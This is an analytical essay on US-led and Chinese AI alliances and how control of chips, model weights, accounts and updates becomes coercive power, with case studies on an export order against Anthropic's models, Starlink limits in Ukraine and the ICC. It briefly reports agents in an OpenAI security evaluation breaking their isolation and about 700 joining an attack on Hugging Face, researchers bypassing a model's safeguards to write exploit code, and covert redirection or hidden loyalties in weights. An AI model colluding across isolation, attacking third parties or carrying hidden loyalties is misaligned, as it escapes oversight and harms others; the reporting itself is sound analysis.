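# How a global AI alliance could concentrate power, and how to judge and limit it

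## What an AI alliance is and how control of AI becomes power

An AI alliance is a group of states that jointly supplies, governs or controls artificial intelligence systems that its members or others use. Two large groupings have formed since December 2025. The United States leads Pax Silica, and China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Both offer their members a share in a technology that very few countries could build alone. Such an alliance may also concentrate power, which means letting a smaller group of people decide important matters without the consent of others. This can happen between states, when one member gains control of something the rest cannot do without. It can also happen within a state, when the government no longer has to win over the officials, soldiers and workers through whom governments have always acted.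 An alliance might equally spread power, since a small state with a real share in a common system has more say than one that is only a customer of a foreign company.

Control of an AI model depends partly on who has the physical means to run it. A trained model is a very large collection of numbers, called its weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computers can run it. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, need a great deal of compute, which means chips and data centres. According to Stead and Hobbs in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. An alliance's host state is the state whose territory and law cover the data centres and companies that run the alliance's systems. An alliance may have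 dozens of members but only one host. The host's position is weaker where developers publish a model's weights, because anyone with enough compute can then run this open-weight model without permission.

### Three forms of alliance

The loosest form of AI alliance is a supply coalition. Its members coordinate over what AI needs, such as minerals, chips, electricity and data centres, and perhaps over access to finished models. Each state keeps its own laws and systems. A member's influence depends on what it can withhold from the others.

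In a joint project, states pool money, compute and researchers to build frontier models. They must then agree where to store the weights, who may run the model and for what purposes. This is harder to negotiate than a supply agreement, because whoever holds the weights can use them without the other members.

The most far-reaching form of AI alliance is an authority that would license, supervise or operate the advanced AI systems of all states, including those that never joined, and could order a shutdown anywhere. If a small group took control of this authority, no one could turn to a supplier outside its control.

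No body today controls autonomous systems worldwide. Pax Silica is a supply coalition and WAICO is mainly a forum for cooperation, and neither has command over its members' models under its founding texts. But the boundaries between these forms are not firm. A supply coalition that controlled every source of advanced chips could decide who trains frontier models, which would give it much of an authority's power without its legal standing.

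### Pax Silica

Seven states signed the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the founding document of Pax Silica, in Washington on 12 December 2025. The signatories list the layers of the supply chain on which they want to work together, from minerals, energy and logistics through semiconductors and compute to frontier models and applications. They want fewer "excessive dependencies", will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, and see a need to cooperate in protecting critical infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control". The declaration contains no binding duties or voting rule and creates no central body. It also leaves open who decides which partners are trusted.

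In practice, Washington may set the alliance's terms. *Pax Silica*, an analysis that the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, published before the European Union joined, takes this view. It distinguishes allies, who help build the supply chain and would have priority in a disruption, from clients, who can keep buying chips and models on terms that the United States sets. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* gives this view some support. It reports that signatories get help buying American AI products, but foreign firms appear to be ineligible for the consortia that export them. Still, the members have things the United States needs, including chip factories in Japan and South Korea, minerals in Australia, and energy and capital in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

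The coalition grew quickly. According to IANS's *AI security* (2026), Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads it, counted 24 members by late June 2026, and 35 countries had signed a separate joint statement on AI opportunity. The European Commission signed for the EU the same month. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), it gave secure chip supplies as a reason and presented international cooperation as a contribution to Europe's own "tech sovereignty".

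In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling the 35 countries that they could not belong to both the American and the Chinese AI camps. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes one line of the draft: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Kazakhstan was then the only state in both groups. The letter was a draft and the declaration has no procedure for expelling anyone, so the pressure came from the risk of losing the AI investment opportunities that members share.

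On 15 November 2026 ten participants signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Besides the United States they were Australia and the United Kingdom, four Asian states (India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea) and three in the Middle East (Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates). The text, which Tulsa Today reprinted together with the State Department's statement, rests on two definitions:

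- Sensitive technologies are those that AI supply chains cannot do without, including goods, software, materials, know-how and the means of producing them. They count as sensitive if "hostile actors" who stole them, received them illegally or otherwise acquired them would gain a real military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the participants. The term also takes in technologies whose unauthorised transfer or misuse could seriously endanger the participants' economic or national security.
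- Critical infrastructure is the physical and digital systems beneath those supply chains on which the participants' security, economies and essential services depend. Ports, transport, communications and energy systems fall under it, and so do the digital platforms that coordinate them, if their disruption, hostile control or a leak of their data would cause significant harm.

The participants also resolved to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five. One would deal with policies that encourage innovation and another with bringing AI into important industries. The other three would cover cooperation on supply chains, hubs and "safe harbors" to protect those chains, and resilience and security more generally. The declaration calls AI "super intelligence", which is the US government's new name for it, as The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply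 chains* explains.

These definitions are broad, and their scope depends largely on who counts as "hostile actors". The signatories do not name China, as Sean Tseng of The Epoch Times points out, and they do not say who decides which actor is hostile. They did agree to draw up a joint list of technologies and supply chains that need protection, according to Outlook India's *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*. Whoever drafts that list will decide much of what the definitions leave open. On the day of the signing, the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop companies headquartered in China and other countries of concern from accessing advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. The rule is an export control, an exercise of a state's legal power to forbid or license supplies to foreigners. It applies to data centres in other countries,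 although only one government issued it. The declaration, which ten governments signed, creates no comparable legal restriction.

China objected the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, called AI a shared asset of humanity and said that nobody should be "forming exclusive groupings".

### China's organisation

WAICO is open to every state. Representatives of 29 countries, including Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The next day, Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the Global South's call. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the same audience that a handful of countries or companies could not be left to govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental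 AI cooperation organization* (2026).

By 12 August, the Chinese foreign minister was speaking of 38 founding states, none of them from the EU or the G7 group of large industrial democracies. China's foreign ministry said China was the first to ratify the agreement, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. The date the agreement took effect is less certain. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, gives 26 November 2026 in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree that accepted the agreement and may have confused the two dates.

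Unlike Pax Silica, WAICO has a constitution. Its work covers only civilian uses of AI, and each member has one vote in its council, which decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The intellectual majority"), by Anna Sytnik, is the best account of the rules. Her criticisms carry some weight because she sits on a Russian expert council for BRICS, to which both Russia and China belong. She observes that equal votes do not give members an equal part in preparing the decisions they vote on. The secretariat works from Shanghai. WAICO intends to take part in aligning technical standards, but it has no permanent independent panel of scientists. It also has no compulsory arbitration of disputes. States, companies and individuals may all donate, with no limit on one donor's share and no compulsory public register of gifts.

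It is hard to say this early how much WAICO will matter. *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, argues against dismissing WAICO as theatre because it can shape how countries use AI without any formal authority over them.

### From control to power

Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants, including when others resist. Controlling an AI system does not automatically give an actor that ability.

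Control of AI starts to become power when others rely on it. A ministry adopts a system because it is cheaper or better than the old one. The staff who used to do the work retire, nobody trains successors, and after some years the ministry could not quickly go back. The service's fallback is the people, machines and models that could still keep it running, and reliance deepens as that fallback decays. Helberg told a congressional committee that the defining question was who would control AI's industrial foundations and who would have to depend on them, according to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*. In remarks at the Hudson Institute, he accused America's opponents of using dependency "as a leash" and also called for American-led systems to be the global default. Countries depend on a default too, so his worry about dependency applies to the coalition's leader as well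 as to its rivals.

Once others rely on a system, whoever controls it can withdraw it, or get their way by threatening to. They can also change what it recommends or whom it serves first, and users may never notice. Governments already use the law to exert such control, as the United States did in its June 2026 order on the models of Anthropic, an American developer. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, complained in Paris that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). The Commission had signed the Pax Silica Declaration about five months earlier.

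AI can also replace people whose cooperation rulers used to need. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have always depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might refuse an order or remove the person who gave it. Ordinary people have had leverage because rulers needed their labour, military service and compliance. If loyal machines do this work, people can no longer stop a ruler by refusing, and in the extreme case a small group could stage a coup with AI systems in place of soldiers. So far the argument for this last step rests on history, whereas governments already experience reliance and withdrawal.

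How near that step is depends on the abilities of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, such as running software or sending commands. In May 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported in "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR considers its test reliable only up to that length. In August METR described how some 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another during a security evaluation, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. But Help Net Security reported in September 2026, in "OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI", that more than half of the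 four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. These results show that agents can do long stretches of technical work and act together in large numbers, but not that they could replace a police force or the staff of a power grid.

Dependence runs in many directions. This is a reasonable objection to the whole argument, because it gives other countries real counterweights, though slow ones. The Elcano Royal Institute counts more than 50 points in the chip supply chain at which a single region holds over 65% of the world market. China refines almost 90% of the world's rare earths, and in 2023 it showed that it would use such a position by imposing export controls on gallium and germanium. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the lithography machines that advanced chipmakers need. In spring 2026 the Atlantic Council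 described the Netherlands as a partner that had declined to sign despite repeated American overtures, though Outlook India lists it among the states that joined at the June summit. Withholding lithography machines reduces the number of chips that others can make in later years, whereas a host state that withdraws a model can stop a service the same day.

### Formal and practical power

Formal power comes from rules, such as those granting votes, vetoes and treaty rights. Practical power is the ability to act, which for an AI system means the ability to run, change or stop it. The members of Pax Silica have almost no formal power over one another because they have nothing to vote on, but the United States has considerable practical power over the rest through its chips, models and export controls. WAICO's members have equal votes, but China hosts the headquarters and is likely to supply much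 of the technology.

Formal power still matters when someone else holds practical power. Officials, engineers and judges in the host state can use it to determine which orders are lawful, and as long as people like them are needed to carry orders out, some may refuse the unlawful ones. That check weakens as AI takes over their work.

### The ten-state example

The gap between the two kinds of power is easier to measure in a hypothetical alliance of ten states, A to J. (The number is unrelated to the ten signatories in San Francisco.) The alliance's council has 100 votes.

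| Invented state | Votes | Role |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | Host state; holds the weights |
| B | 15 | Member |
| C | 10 | Member |
| D to J | 5 each, 35 together | Members |

The invented alliance runs three services for all its members. An electricity dispatch system decides minute by minute which power stations run and where the current goes. A mediation service proposes settlements when members, or groups within them, are in conflict. A public-safety system monitors for threats and directs police and emergency crews.

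Suppose that a decision needs more than 50 votes. A cannot pass anything alone, and the other nine hold 60 votes between them, so they can outvote A. This will not happen often, because A reaches 55 with B alone, with C and one small state, or with any three small states. To pass a decision that A opposes, the others need B, C and at least six of the seven small states.

Now suppose A's government has quarrelled with J and wants to cut J off from the dispatch system, but the other nine members win a council vote, 60 to 40, to keep the service running. The model weights are still in data centres in A, and the people who operate them answer to A's ministers and courts. If A's government orders the operators to cut J off despite the vote, and they obey, J's engineers have to run the grid with whatever fallback they have kept.

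## Finding who can cut off, withhold or redirect the AI systems

In the invented alliance, everyone knows that A holds the weights. The members of a real alliance first have to find out which state or company is in A's position, and the answer may differ from one service to the next. They can do this by listing the layers that a service needs and asking the same questions about each one. Most AI services need six layers:

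- chips, which fail over time and which a growing service needs more of;
- data centres, with their electricity, cooling and staff;
- the weights of the model;
- user accounts, through which the operator decides whose requests the model will answer, whether they come from a person or from other software;
- updates, which replace the model or alter its instructions, filters and settings;
- permission to act, meaning the passwords, connections and legal authority that let an agent open a circuit breaker, for example, or send out a police car.

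For each layer, the questions are who can stop it, who can change it, under whose law they would act, how fast they could do it, and who would notice.

A service needs all its layers to work, so anyone who can stop one layer can stop the whole service. A substitute for that layer reduces that power only if a different party controls the substitute and the service can switch to it in time. For example, a second data centre in the same country helps if the first one catches fire, but that country's government could shut down both.

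Usually, both a company and a government that can give it orders are able to stop a layer. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, argues that states keep formidable powers over infrastructure, strategic inputs and firms, while a small number of companies decide what frontier AI to build and when to release it. An official who records only the company or only the government will miss the risk from the other.

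Whoever controls a layer can cut off a service that people already use. They can also withhold something new, such as a better model or more chips. Or they can redirect the system, so that it keeps running but does something its users did not choose.

### Why redirection is harder to detect

Users notice a cutoff at once because their requests fail, but redirection is harder to notice because they still get answers and most have nothing to compare them with. Anthropic has used a harmless kind of redirection since July 2026. When its filters block a request to its model Fable 5, a less capable model, Opus 4.8, handles it and the user gets a notice (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Without the notice, the user would see a plausible, perhaps slightly worse answer and probably not suspect anything.

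The people who run a service may not know which model it uses. Software often calls a model by an alias, a name that the supplier can point to a different version at any time, and some tools adopt a supplier's newest model automatically. After the US order described below, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check their aliases, routing rules and fallback settings for links to the suspended models.

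Outcome figures are of limited help in detecting tampering. Suppose the ten-state alliance has 40 hours of electricity shortage a year, and in each of those hours the dispatch system must cut supply to one state. A fair system would give each state a one-in-ten chance of being cut each time, or four hours of cuts a year on average. Now suppose A changes a setting that doubles J's average to eight hours. J's government may become suspicious, but even under a fair system J would have eight hours or more in about one year in 24, and at least one of the ten states would in more than a third of years. So J could not prove tampering from one year's figures. Its engineers would need the data behind each decision and a trusted copy of the system to rerun them. A hidden loyalty in the weights could be even harder to find, since it might have no effect for years.

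### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The best real example of a cut-off began on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday the 12th, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. It now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, with no exception for citizens of allied countries or its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The same day, Anthropic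 announced that it was switching both models off for everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Anthropic's customers had no warning, and it is less clear how much Anthropic had. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) gives the administration's version, that Amazon had raised concerns about the safeguards and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complains that the letter contained no specific details and that the company had received only verbal evidence.

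#### The legal instrument

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, sends these letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for exports that would otherwise need none, and it does not have to publish a rule first. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letters do not necessarily go through the review by other departments that licence applications do (S&P Global, 2026). BIS can therefore act quickly, and few people can object beforehand.

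Lutnick gave two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the government also gave this risk as its reason for acting.

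Lawyers found the use of these powers surprising. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked it. BIS had never used a regulation about particular countries to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

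These seem to me-too-late objections from a user's point of view: whatever their merits, a lawsuit takes far longer than switching off a model.

On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the public notice process in the 2018 act, what would persuade it to lift the order, and who in the administration would decide. Rep. Liccardo's office published their questions as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Since legislators in the host state had to ask, officials in other countries are unlikely to have known the answers.

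#### The dispute over the security risk

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. In its own tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. If that is right, the order denied Chinese or Russian intelligence very little that they could not get elsewhere.

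Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government's caution has some merit. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model, and that Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. Officials might reasonably worry that one small gap would lead to a larger one. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he named the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the body that makes such assessments. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

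The June order may also have had other motives. According to Fortune (2026), the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after a dispute over limits on military use. This does not prove that the dispute influenced the order, but a foreign ministry that lost access that Friday evening could not have ruled it out, and it had no part in the assessment.

#### Allied governments and the terms of the lifting

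Axios reports that the loss stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world, though it does not name them or describe the damage. Allies that had cooperated before the launch got no exemption. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, but its British staff still counted as foreign nationals.

US organisations regained access first. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations on a list attached to his letter, and to their foreign employees, but he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the listed organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. When the department lifted the controls on both models four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its international partners. The list matters more for an alliance than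 the original ban does, because approving users by name also lets a government refuse particular ones.

The conditions of 30 June applied to the company, which agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also promised the US government early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and compute for testing them. It also trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but stops more harmless coding requests than before. Talks between one government and one company therefore changed the model that users in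 every country got back. Anthropic announced the change but did not need users' consent.

Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch". The term fairly describes its reach, since one state's order took the models away from users everywhere within hours. The case is much weaker evidence of coercion. The controls lasted 18 days, Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the published conditions included no demands on foreign governments. Fable 5 was only three days old, so hardly any public service could have come to depend on it. Nobody has yet seen what happens when a host state withholds an established system from an ally for months to get something in return.

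A government may be able to limit access to an AI system without issuing an order. In the same month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the US government, at the administration's request. S&P Global reported that Kessler later told Congress that BIS could restrict models whose developers ignore the voluntary process for sharing them with the government before release. Since June, a developer that refuses a request from Washington risks such a restriction.

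### Export controls on chips

Control over chips works more slowly, because a data centre can keep using the chips it has after deliveries stop. Before November 2026, suppliers needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries. They also needed one to supply companies headquartered in China and other restricted countries, wherever those companies operated, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains. The US had relaxed part of its policy in January, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to send certain chips to China and Macau.

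But a Chinese company could still rent computing power from a data centre in a third country. The Commerce rule that BIS (2026) announced on the day of the San Francisco signing restricts this, and took effect on 19 November. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world gives, or will give, companies based in restricted countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work between linked sites. If a data centre will not share information about how it checks its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew.

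The rule also applies to chips already bought and installed. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an operator who later starts renting out restricted amounts of computing power must ask BIS for authorisation at that point. Those already doing so have 90 days from the rule's effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. So a data centre on a member's territory, owned by a local company, can still need Washington's permission to take on a customer. This power over allies is limited. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule does not ban American chips in allied countries, and a data centre without customers from restricted countries faces mainly paperwork.

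Some allies face further restrictions. Suppliers now need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States. A similar requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions between approved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Israeli chip designers cannot get the "authorized" status that would make it easier to have their advanced chips manufactured, and those without prior approval face immediate disruption. Singapore, the Emirates and Israel all signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, and four days later they were subject to new restrictions that the coalition's leader had written alone. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser, according to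 A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

The same rule removed a control on the weights of advanced closed models. BIS had introduced the control in January 2025, in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, but never enforced it. The removal should give a member state little comfort, because there was no published rule on Fable 5 when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, and the new rule on data centres also lets BIS impose a licence requirement by informing a company directly.

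### The procedure in the ten-state example

The table applies the questions to the invented alliance's electricity dispatch system. In this example, A's companies run the data centres, manage the accounts and write the updates.

| Layer | Who can stop it | Who can change it | Under whose law | How fast | Who would notice a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | A; suppliers, by refusing replacements | A | A's; the suppliers' own | Minutes for A; months or years for suppliers | Staff in A |
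| Data centres | A | A | A's | Minutes | Staff in A |
| Weights | A | A | A's | Minutes | Staff in A; others only through testing |
| User accounts | A | A | A's | Minutes | The state that loses access |
| Updates | A | A | A's | Hours | Staff in A; others if A tells them |
| Permission to act | Each member, for its own grid | Each member | That member's | Minutes | That member's engineers |

The mediation and public-safety services run on the same models in the same data centres, so A can stop them in the same way. The council's 100 votes do not appear in the table because nobody needs a vote to operate any of these layers. J controls one layer, because it can disconnect its own grid from the system whenever it likes. J can therefore refuse the service, but this control does not help it keep the service if A cuts it off.

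After the 60 to 40 vote in J's favour, A's government could order the operator to close J's accounts and leave the other eight members alone. It would not have to shut down a data centre, which would cut off A too. In June 2026 Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans, so Americans also lost the models, and the US government faced voters and companies at home who wanted them back. If an alliance gives each member state its own accounts, the host can cut off another member without cutting off its own people, so it faces less pressure to relent.

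## Measuring how far infrastructure depends on the alliance

A's ability to close another member's accounts gives it power only if losing the service would hurt that member. A state has little to fear if its engineers could take over the grid the same afternoon, but if it would need four months to find a replacement, it might agree to almost anything to keep the service running. An official can roughly estimate where a country falls between these two cases, and use that to judge how much the country should be willing to pay to become less dependent.

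### How shared infrastructure becomes leverage

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, explain how states can use shared networks against one another. Global networks tend to grow unevenly. A bank that wants to exchange payment messages joins the system most other banks already use, and the busiest firms gain experience and cut their costs. Eventually most traffic passes through a few hubs. Companies build these hubs for efficiency and profit, but each hub lies within some state's jurisdiction, very often that of the United States. That state can watch the traffic, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. It can also deny others access to the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

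A state can use a hub on its territory against other countries only if it has laws and agencies through which it can give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman compare two networks. The United States and its European allies could monitor SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international transfers, and could also exclude countries from it. On the internet, the United States could watch a great deal of traffic but had no institutions for making its companies cut other countries off. The June 2026 order to Anthropic suggests that it now has such institutions for frontier AI models. Companies might also use their position for their own ends. Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that technology firms could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content moderation.

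The operator's ability to monitor members also matters. An electricity dispatch system needs live data from the grid it runs, so in the invented ten-state alliance, A's operators would see every member's power flows and shortages, and how often each member's engineers overrule the system. They could work out which member was least able to cope with a cut-off, possibly before that member's own government knew.

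The argument is weaker for AI than for banking. A bank needs SWIFT because the other banks use it, whereas a ministry can usually switch to a different AI model whichever one its neighbours use. The cost of switching and the small number of suppliers hold the ministry back. But a dispatch system that balances electricity across ten countries is a true network, and a state that leaves it also loses the coordination with its neighbours.

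Farrell and Newman see other limits. The oil market has so many sellers that no state can control it from a single point. States that fear coercion also look for alternatives. An American ban on the telecoms company ZTE, for example, led China to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* argues that the order on Anthropic's models similarly strengthened existing ambitions for "AI sovereignty". According to Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence*, American leverage will last only while American models are much better than the alternatives and allies find the terms credible. So a host that uses its leverage too often may gradually lose it.

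### The satellite service in Ukraine

The longest record of such dependence is about satellites, not AI. Ukraine's forces rely on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX, and on Starshield, a military version that SpaceX provides under US government contracts.

The first reported shutdown dates from about 30 September 2022, when Ukraine was retaking territory around Kherson. *Elon Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Sept 2022*, a 2025 Reuters investigation carried by Mint, cites three people familiar with the order. They said that Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in the area and that staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. A Ukrainian military official said that troops therefore failed to encircle a Russian position at Beryslav, although Ukraine later recaptured the town. SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" without saying what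 was wrong. People often confuse this episode with a story about Crimea from the same month. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had switched off coverage there before a Ukrainian attack. Musk replied that there had been no coverage to switch off and that he had refused a request to provide it. Isaacson conceded that his account was flawed.

In mid-October 2026, Ukrainian drones that flew faster than about 160 km/h began to lose their Starshield connection and crash. SpaceX lifted some restrictions later that month, but the speed limit returned over Russian-occupied territory in early November. The limit was still in force when Mint's *Elon Musk shifts the blame for throttling Starshield in Ukraine* described the dispute over who was responsible.

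Who ordered the limits is still disputed. On 16 October, Banco and Slattery (2026) reported in *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* that Reuters' sources traced the order to the White House. A senior US official denied that President Trump had given such an order, according to Hindustan Times' *Starshield, the SpaceX satellite service Ukraine’s drones rely on*. CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine* (2026) says Musk decided on the limits. Musk has given contradictory accounts. He wrote that the US military and ultimately the president decide on any limits, and on 18 November he said that he had no control over Starshield. But Cybernews' *Here’s how Starlink disruptions harmed Ukraine’s defenses* (2026) reports a post in which he said that he had ordered the restriction because Ukraine was breaking the terms of service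 by using Starlink for strikes that kill people. Even politicians in the host state do not know who gave the order. James Himes, the incoming chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, has asked Musk whether SpaceX acted alone, and has written that his committee cannot fund systems that "the government will not fully control", according to Kyiv Independent's *Incoming Democratic chairman warns US lawmakers could halt SpaceX funding* (2026).

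Some people suspect that the limits are meant to push Ukraine into concessions in peace talks. If they are right, this would be a clear case of coercion through a service that an army had come to depend on. The only evidence so far is anonymous opinions about motives.

The damage is easier to assess, and it varies widely between tasks. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, estimated that Ukraine shot down about 74% of Russia's jet-powered drones between 14 and 24 October, compared with 77% before. The limits did more harm to Ukraine's strikes on Russian supply lines. Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on* reports that pilots told the Wall Street Journal that slower drones were easier to shoot down and that they needed more of them to hit each target. Russia's experience suggests that a full cut-off can lead to lost territory. Its forces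 also used Starlink until SpaceX blocked them in February 2026, and CBS News credits the block with a Ukrainian gain of more than 150 square miles.

Ukraine had substitutes, but each had a drawback:

- Cellular networks cover only some areas, and Russia can jam them more easily.
- Mesh networks, in which drones relay signals to one another, need expensive equipment and often delay the video.
- HiSKY, an Israeli satellite provider, needs specialists present during missions.
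- OneWeb, a European satellite network, is far smaller than Starlink and its terminals cost more.

Many drones also have to go back to the manufacturer before they can use another system. A planner who only counts alternative suppliers would miss this delay.

In January 2026 Ukraine asked SpaceX to set up a list of approved users so that Russian drones could not use Starlink. SpaceX agreed, and in the process Ukrainian drone units had to move to Starshield contracts. This access rule kept the enemy out, but it also put Ukraine's fast-moving drones in one category of service that someone could later limit separately.

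### The email account at the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague depends on American companies for email, office software and evidence storage. On 6 February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and had moved to a Swiss provider.

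Microsoft (2025) replied on 28 May that it had "at no point" ceased or suspended its services to the ICC. Brad Smith, the company's president, told journalists much the same, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Microsoft also mentioned a process "that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services", but did not say who disconnected him. So the company accepts that one ICC official lost his access, but denies that the Court as a whole did.

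The case concerns ordinary software, although the prosecutor's office also uses AI to sort the information it receives. It is useful here because it took so little to cause alarm. Under US law, anyone who provides services to a sanctioned person risks up to 20 years in prison. The law is vague about what counts as a service, so companies may withdraw more than it requires. JusticeInfo's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* (2026) reports that the sanctions, which by then covered eleven people, had slowed the prosecutor's work but not stopped investigations. Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar who studies the office's use of technology, expects that sanctions on the whole Court would bring it to a halt.

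The Court had done little to prepare. Herman von Hebel, its registrar from 2013, recalls that nobody discussed the nationality of suppliers, and says the member states' "zero growth" budget policy harmed both efficiency and IT security. After the sanctions began, staff reportedly made backup copies of evidence in case Microsoft had to stop working with the Court. In October 2025 the Court confirmed that it was moving from Microsoft Office to OpenDesk, open-source software from a German public company. It was still working with Microsoft when JusticeInfo published its report.

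### Calculating the loss

Three numbers give a first estimate of the losses from a cut-off: the share of the service that the fallback cannot take over, the daily loss for each part of that share, and the number of days until a replacement works.

Loss = uncovered share × daily loss per point × days to replacement

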